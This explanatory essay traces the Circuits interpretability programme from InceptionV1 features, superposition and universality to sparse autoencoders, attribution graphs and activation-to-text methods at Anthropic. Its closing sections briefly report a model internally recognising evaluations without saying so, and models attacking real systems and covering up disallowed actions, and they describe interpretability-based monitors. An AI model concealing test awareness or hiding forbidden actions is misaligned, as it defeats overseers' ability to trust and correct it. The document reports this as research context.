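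This is probably the best evidence in the thread, because a badly mistaken account of the algorithm would be unlikely to produce a working detector. It shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but not that the natural neurons do nothing else. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that many smaller weights leading into those neurons remained unexplained.

### A feature nobody expected

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that the team had not expected to find. Each responds when one side of its field of view contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. A typical example is a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. The finding addresses the worry that the method might work only on features people can guess in advance, such as curves.

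The team learned how these neurons work by factorizing their weights, much as *Building Blocks* had factorized activations. All fifteen detectors turned out to use the same two groups of earlier neurons. One group responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, whatever their orientation. On the side where a detector responds to fine texture, its weights from the fine group are positive and its weights from the coarse group are negative. On the other side, the signs are reversed.

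The next layer uses the detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Eight of the 20 neurons most strongly connected to them help detect boundaries. These later neurons mostly ignore which side has the fine detail, as one would expect, since either side of a boundary can have it.

### Dog heads, cars and superposition

Later layers have larger circuits. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for recognizing them. Olah and colleagues traced one circuit for detecting dog heads through four layers. For three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Neurons at the end of the circuit respond to either pathway, so they detect a dog's head whichever way it faces.

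The weights indicate that the position of features matters, and that the network does not use the simpler method of detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. For instance, neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. More direct connections also bypass the two pathways, so the circuit is not the only way that parts of a dog's head influence the later detectors.

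In the car circuit, a neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. But the next layer has no equally clean car detector. The network spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs.

*Zoom In* named this superposition. The proposed explanation is that it saves neurons. A layer with n neurons can fit only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but exponentially many at almost right angles. If each feature has its own direction, a later neuron can recover one with a dot product, though it also picks up a little of every other active feature. This works well if few features are active at once, and photographs seldom show a car and a dog in the same place.

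Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, such as the one for cats and cars that *Feature Visualization* had described. It also makes weights much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them links 25 pairs of meanings. A large positive weight might exist because wheels are evidence for cars, but also link wheels to dogs as a side effect, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which link is useful.

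The car circuit is only one example, and it suggests superposition without showing why it happens. It does count against the explanation that the network can't separate cars from dogs, because mixed4c had already separated them. Researchers at Anthropic later studied superposition in toy models and used sparse autoencoders to look for the underlying features.

### Do other networks have the same features?

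In 2020 the team described its evidence for universality as anecdotal. It had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in three other convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and some of the same low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. Earlier researchers had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but correlation doesn't show that two neurons detect the same feature, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would also be highly correlated. A proper test would check whether several networks have the same feature and compute it in the same way.

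*High-Low Frequency Detectors* came closer to this standard. The detectors appear 29% to 33% of the way through AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. Factorizing the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 again gave one group of neurons for fine textures and one for coarse textures. So for this small circuit, at least, the connections recur along with the feature. However, all of these are convolutional networks, and most were trained on the same photographs.

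Vision transformers are a harder test because their design is so different. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in the second layer of one. Each is tuned to a particular angle, and together they cover the full range. They were features from a sparse autoencoder rather than single neurons, which fits the first claim's emphasis on directions. The transformer also had features that reflect its own design, such as one that detects L-shaped corners only when they line up with its grid of patches.

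*Zoom In* said that if neuroscientists found a feature in animals that had first been discovered in artificial networks, this would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had proposed high-low frequency detectors as a possible example.

Neuroscientists have found something very similar in mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded neurons while mice looked at photographs and trained a network to predict the responses. They used this model to generate 20 images for each neuron that differed as much as possible but should all activate that neuron strongly. When they showed the images to the same mice, the neurons responded at about 75% of the level for their single best image, while the model had predicted 85%.

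Many of the neurons divided their field of view into two parts, one that required a fixed pattern and one that accepted any piece of a particular texture. In about 77% of neurons, the part that accepted a texture preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, explained in a University of Göttingen release that such differences in texture help to separate an object from its background.

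Ding and colleagues write that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors and may be a feature biological and artificial vision share. The match is not exact, because the InceptionV1 neurons have no known equivalent of the fixed pattern. Some of the evidence about boundaries comes from the model of the mouse neurons, not from the mice themselves. Researchers still need to look for similar neurons in other species, including primates. Even so, this is much better evidence than the Circuits team had in 2020, and it concerns a feature they had not expected.

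Results from studies of whole layers are more mixed. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models on 22,248 images of objects. They measured how similar the images' representations were in the layer just before each model's output, and broke this pattern of similarities down into 50 dimensions, such as one for animals or one for a certain texture. They then scored each dimension by how well it matched its counterparts in the other models, with 0 meaning a chance match and 1 a perfect one.

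The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even repeated runs of the analysis on a single model reached only about 0.84, so the best dimensions scored roughly two thirds of what was achievable. The most universal dimensions were also easier to understand. Human raters found no clear meaning in only 4% of them, compared with 78% of the least universal.

This is good news for anyone hoping to apply what they learn about one model to others, but Mahner and colleagues call the convergence "far from complete". Dimensions found in only one model contributed as much to that model's pattern of similarities as the shared ones did. The study did not examine neurons or weights, and two models could arrive at the same dimension through different circuits. Universality therefore seems to hold for some features and partly for whole layers, but the evidence for circuits is still limited to a few small cases.

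### What would prove a circuit wrong

Many researchers in 2020 doubted that neurons had meanings. Some had argued that networks rely mostly on texture, or on patterns that people can't perceive. Others had argued that the interpretable neurons matter less to a network than the uninterpretable ones, or that researchers had misread them. Olah illustrated the risk of misreading with a neuron that seems to detect dog heads but might instead detect snouts across a large field of view, or a kind of fur found only on heads.

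The initial evidence for what the neuron detects was a feature visualization, which showed a snout, eyes and fur arranged as a head. That evidence looks weaker now that Geirhos and colleagues have shown that optimized images can be processed along different paths in the network than photographs. Circuits provide separate evidence, since the weights show which earlier neurons the detector uses and where. This evidence is not fully independent, because the team relied partly on visualizations to decide what those earlier neurons detect, and a mistake there would carry over into the circuit.

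Olah and colleagues replied to the sceptics more generally by proposing that interpretability borrow its standards from natural science. Researchers usually judged interpretability methods by benchmarks or by whether they helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed treating a network like an organism and making falsifiable claims about it. Claims about a whole network are hard to test, but anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights.

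In the dog-head circuit, the team removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, which caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, as their account of the two pathways implies. *Zoom In* promised a fuller test of this circuit by editing its weights, but none of the thread's nine articles is devoted to it.

A second kind of test asks how much of the network's behaviour a circuit accounts for. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses the ratio

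faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the score for the correct class, G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced by typical values. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, circuits made of single neurons scored 61.4% in one vision transformer, and circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features scored 94.1%. This supports the first two claims, provided that features are directions. It is bad news for reading networks one neuron at a time, at least in transformers. The circuits are also coarser than the ones in Distill, because they average over all positions in the image.

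Precise claims about circuits are necessarily narrow. *Zoom In* expressed the hope that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a whole model into statements about its circuits, but the thread did not do this for InceptionV1. In his talk, Olah said that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network" and challenged the field to fully explain just one.

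## How the Circuits programme moved to language models at Anthropic

On 2 July 2021, a few months after the last Circuits articles, Distill's editors suspended the journal for a year and warned that the break might last indefinitely. The journal has not resumed publication. Several of the volunteers had burned out, partly because they had the conflicting roles of coaching authors and deciding whether to accept their work. An editorial update, Distill (2018), had already described this combination as paralysing.

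Few people wanted to write in Distill's style, so its editors wrote a fair share of its articles, and some critics considered this a kind of corruption. Outside acting editors had handled *Feature Visualization*, *Building Blocks* and *Activation Atlas*, but the criticism continued, and the editors held back several articles that they thought readers would value. They concluded that most authors would do better to self-publish on standalone websites.

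Olah co-founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and that December its interpretability team opened its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Shan Carter later joined him at Anthropic. Nick Cammarata, who had labelled the curve images, stayed at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire.

The team invites comments from outsiders and publishes some of them, but no independent editor decides what appears on the new site. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces several experts' responses to a July 2026 paper. One of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), describes several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, during which the paper changed partly in response to their questions. They probably examined it more closely than most journal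 reviewers would. However, Anthropic chooses the commentators, and they can't reject the paper.

### From image filters to attention heads

InceptionV1's weights form small grids that people can view as images. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, has no weights that are as easy to view. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process each token separately.

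Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, started by leaving out the MLP layers. They studied models with at most two layers of attention, in which much of the computation reduces to products of matrices. With one layer, the scores for the token that follows position i are

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U Wʰ_OV W_E tⱼ

Here tⱼ identifies the token at position j, W_E turns it into a vector, and W_U turns vectors into scores. Aʰᵢⱼ is how much head h attends from position i to position j, and Wʰ_OV determines what the head copies from there. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can represent little more than which tokens tend to follow which others. Each head adds patterns of three tokens, such as "keep … in mind".

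This formula predicts a type of mistake, because the attention pattern depends on both the earlier token and the current one, but what the head copies depends only on the earlier token. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers found errors of this type in the weights.

With two layers, heads can work together. The team found pairs in which a first-layer head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A second-layer head then finds an earlier place where the current token occurred and copies whatever came next. If an unusual surname has followed "Professor" once, the model will tend to predict it after the next "Professor". The researchers called the second head an induction head. It works even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it can't just be recalling common phrases.

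This was a circuit in the sense of *Zoom In*, with an algorithm readable from the weights. But the team had made little progress on MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters. Olah recalled in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) that they had no way at the time to extract the features.

### Three features in two neurons

The car circuit had suggested that networks store features in superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks small enough to show when this happens. The input x is a list of feature values, most of them usually zero. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of neurons, h, and then tries to recover it:

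h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on important features.

In an example with three features, two neurons and b set to zero, the features have directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. The network recovers each feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction.

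| Active features | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, it interferes with each of the other two by −0.5, and the ReLU removes the interference. When two are active, the network recovers both at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the network recovers none of them.

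Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. The alternative is to give two features a neuron each and ignore the third. Suppose each feature is active, at a value of 1, with probability p, independently of the others. Ignoring the third feature gives an average squared error of p. With superposition, the squared error is 0.5 when exactly two features are active, 3 when all three are, and zero otherwise, so the average is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. At p = 0.1 the averages are 0.1 and 0.0165, so the error with superposition is about six times smaller. At p = 0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.5625, so superposition is slightly worse.

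The trained networks behaved much like this. When features were common, the networks represented only the most important ones. As features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, often arranging them in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. Versions without the ReLU never used superposition. The experiment shows that superposition can be a good solution and that training can find it, but it can't establish that superposition is why a neuron in a real network responds to both cats and cars, because the researchers chose the features in advance.

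### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does store features in superposition, one could try to recover them by learning a large set of directions and explaining each activation vector with just a few. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. Their sparse autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

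x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

and training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The vector x holds the 512 activations, f gives the strength of each learned feature, and the columns of W_dec are the features' directions. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, so that the autoencoder uses few at a time.

The version the team studied most closely split the 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. One responded to Arabic script, others to DNA sequences or legal language. Without knowing which were features and which were neurons, a rater scored each on how well an explanation fitted it. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis, while the median feature scored 12.

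Researchers chose the number of features, though, and larger autoencoders often split one feature into several. A feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three. This complicates the first claim in *Zoom In*, that features are the basic units of a network, because it's unclear which size of autoencoder finds the basic ones.

Other teams took up the method quickly. The OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a 16-million-feature autoencoder trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. Anthropic scaled its own version to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified that feature, the model described itself as the bridge.

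Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 the same year. The ten curve neurons from 2020 left gaps in the range of orientations, and in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* she reported features, each a combination of neurons, that fill some of these gaps. Curves are a useful test because the Circuits team had studied them so closely that a spurious curve detector should be fairly easy to recognize. Her autoencoders also separated some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. However, her work covered only early layers, so it did not include the cat-and-car neuron, which is in a late layer.

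### Tracing the route to an answer

In March 2025, Anthropic published two companion papers on how features connect to each other, which identifying features alone does not show. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a method for tracing these connections, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

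The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the layers' outputs from their inputs instead of reproducing one set of activations. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. For a given prompt, the researchers add back whatever the replacement gets wrong, as separate "error" nodes. They also fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The effect of one feature on another is then linear, apart from the later feature's own threshold:

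contribution of feature s to feature t = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ adds up the weights along every path between them. *Building Blocks* used a similar product, but had to hope that the layers in between were nearly linear. Here the researchers make them linear. The resulting diagram, after they prune the weak connections, is an attribution graph.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before the second line began, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. These interventions on the original model matter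 because a graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer in a different way.

The method often fails to explain an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues said the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended where it did, because the method fixes the attention patterns, and the error nodes have no interpretation. Each graph covers one prompt, so it shows much less about the network as a whole than a circuit read from InceptionV1's weights does.

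### Other lineages

Anthropic's programme is part of the larger field of "mechanistic interpretability", a name Olah coined in part to separate reverse engineering from saliency maps and similar methods. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe identify four ways the term is used. The narrowest technical sense requires a claim about causes, and a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The term can also refer to the community that grew up around AI safety, or to interpretability research in general.

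Saphra and Wiegreffe describe an older community in natural language processing that had studied the internals of language models for years. Its researchers trained probes to see what information a layer held, and by 2020 they were intervening on neurons and attention heads to measure their causal effects. The newer community often worked separately and sometimes rediscovered what the older one knew. Current work on language-model internals therefore comes only partly from Distill. Its distinctive inheritance from Distill is the ambition to explain a network completely, feature by feature and connection by connection.

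The review *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists Distill's 2017 and 2018 articles among early work on single units, and describes sparse autoencoders and circuits as later attempts to get beyond them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as any representation of a human-interpretable concept. This allows a wider range of geometry than the 2020 definition, because a feature can be a curved surface in the space of activations as well as a direction. The new definition also sets a stricter standard of evidence, in that changing a feature should change the behaviour associated with its concept.

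### Doubts about the foundations

Some of the most thorough criticism comes from people who do this work. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field lacks a satisfactory definition of a feature and doesn't know how to divide a network into its natural parts. Sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions and that few are active at once. If either assumption is wrong, the autoencoder will still return a list of features, and many may look sensible. Sharkey and colleagues present these as problems to solve rather than reasons to give up. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* makes a related objection, that the features are underdetermined because a model's activity can be decomposed in more than one way.

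*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best available autoencoders into a language model usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to report this damage on a scale that made it look small. Leo Gao basically agreed, but proposed judging autoencoders by both their reconstruction and how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda replied that nobody really knew how to measure autoencoders' quality and that they might be useful anyway.

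Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, directly tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. A simple linear probe on the raw activations did almost perfectly. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. By December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems they could solve directly and measure progress on, as they explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

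A probe needs examples of whatever it is supposed to detect, while an autoencoder may find something nobody thought to look for. Anthropic uses autoencoders mainly for this kind of discovery. According to the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, researchers find a worrying transcript, see which features are active in it, and sometimes turn those features into monitors. The update calls the process unwieldy because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax. When researchers averaged activations over a whole turn of conversation before decomposing them, an AI judge preferred the resulting features as a complete description of the turn 77% of the time. However, these features were worse for picking out a turn from ten, at 74% compared with 95% for the usual kind.

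I'm inclined to read the DeepMind result narrowly.

 It shows that autoencoders are a poor substitute for probes where labelled examples exist, and it leaves open how good they are at discovery.

### A dispute over superposition

In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, challenged the case for superposition itself in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and Olah misread the car circuit. He now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from the dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with a structure that would support superposition. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

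Cammarata blames InceptionV1's messy late layers on its architecture and weak tools. He trained versions with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, and did not combine unrelated ones. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these "poles" have one main function. If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly and would often not need a sparse autoencoder.

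Other researchers were less impressed, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

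A companion paper from Goodfire makes a claim that is easier to measure. In the tested parts of one model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons for each token raised the prediction error by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in error in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. This suggests that explanations in terms of neurons will get longer as models grow, even if every neuron has a clear meaning, which the study didn't test.

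### Reading activations as text

Anthropic's main papers of 2026 depend less on decomposing a model into parts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes activations in ordinary prose instead of as a list of features. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped auditors find cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

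Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can't directly check a description of an activation because nobody knows what the activation encodes. They use reconstruction as a substitute, but a description could contain a false detail and still allow a good reconstruction. Training also does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods.

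The July paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that records how a small change in each number at one layer would affect each number at a later layer. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one linear map per layer. Some positions contribute very noisy gradients, so a version in Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) groups similar activations, computes a map for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The July paper used the lens to identify a limited set of representations that a model can report and reason with. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026)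 compares them to the small part of human brain activity that is consciously accessible.

On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) made the change of direction explicit. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalize. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better.

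Lindsey also gives reasons that have little to do with the old approach's failings. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.
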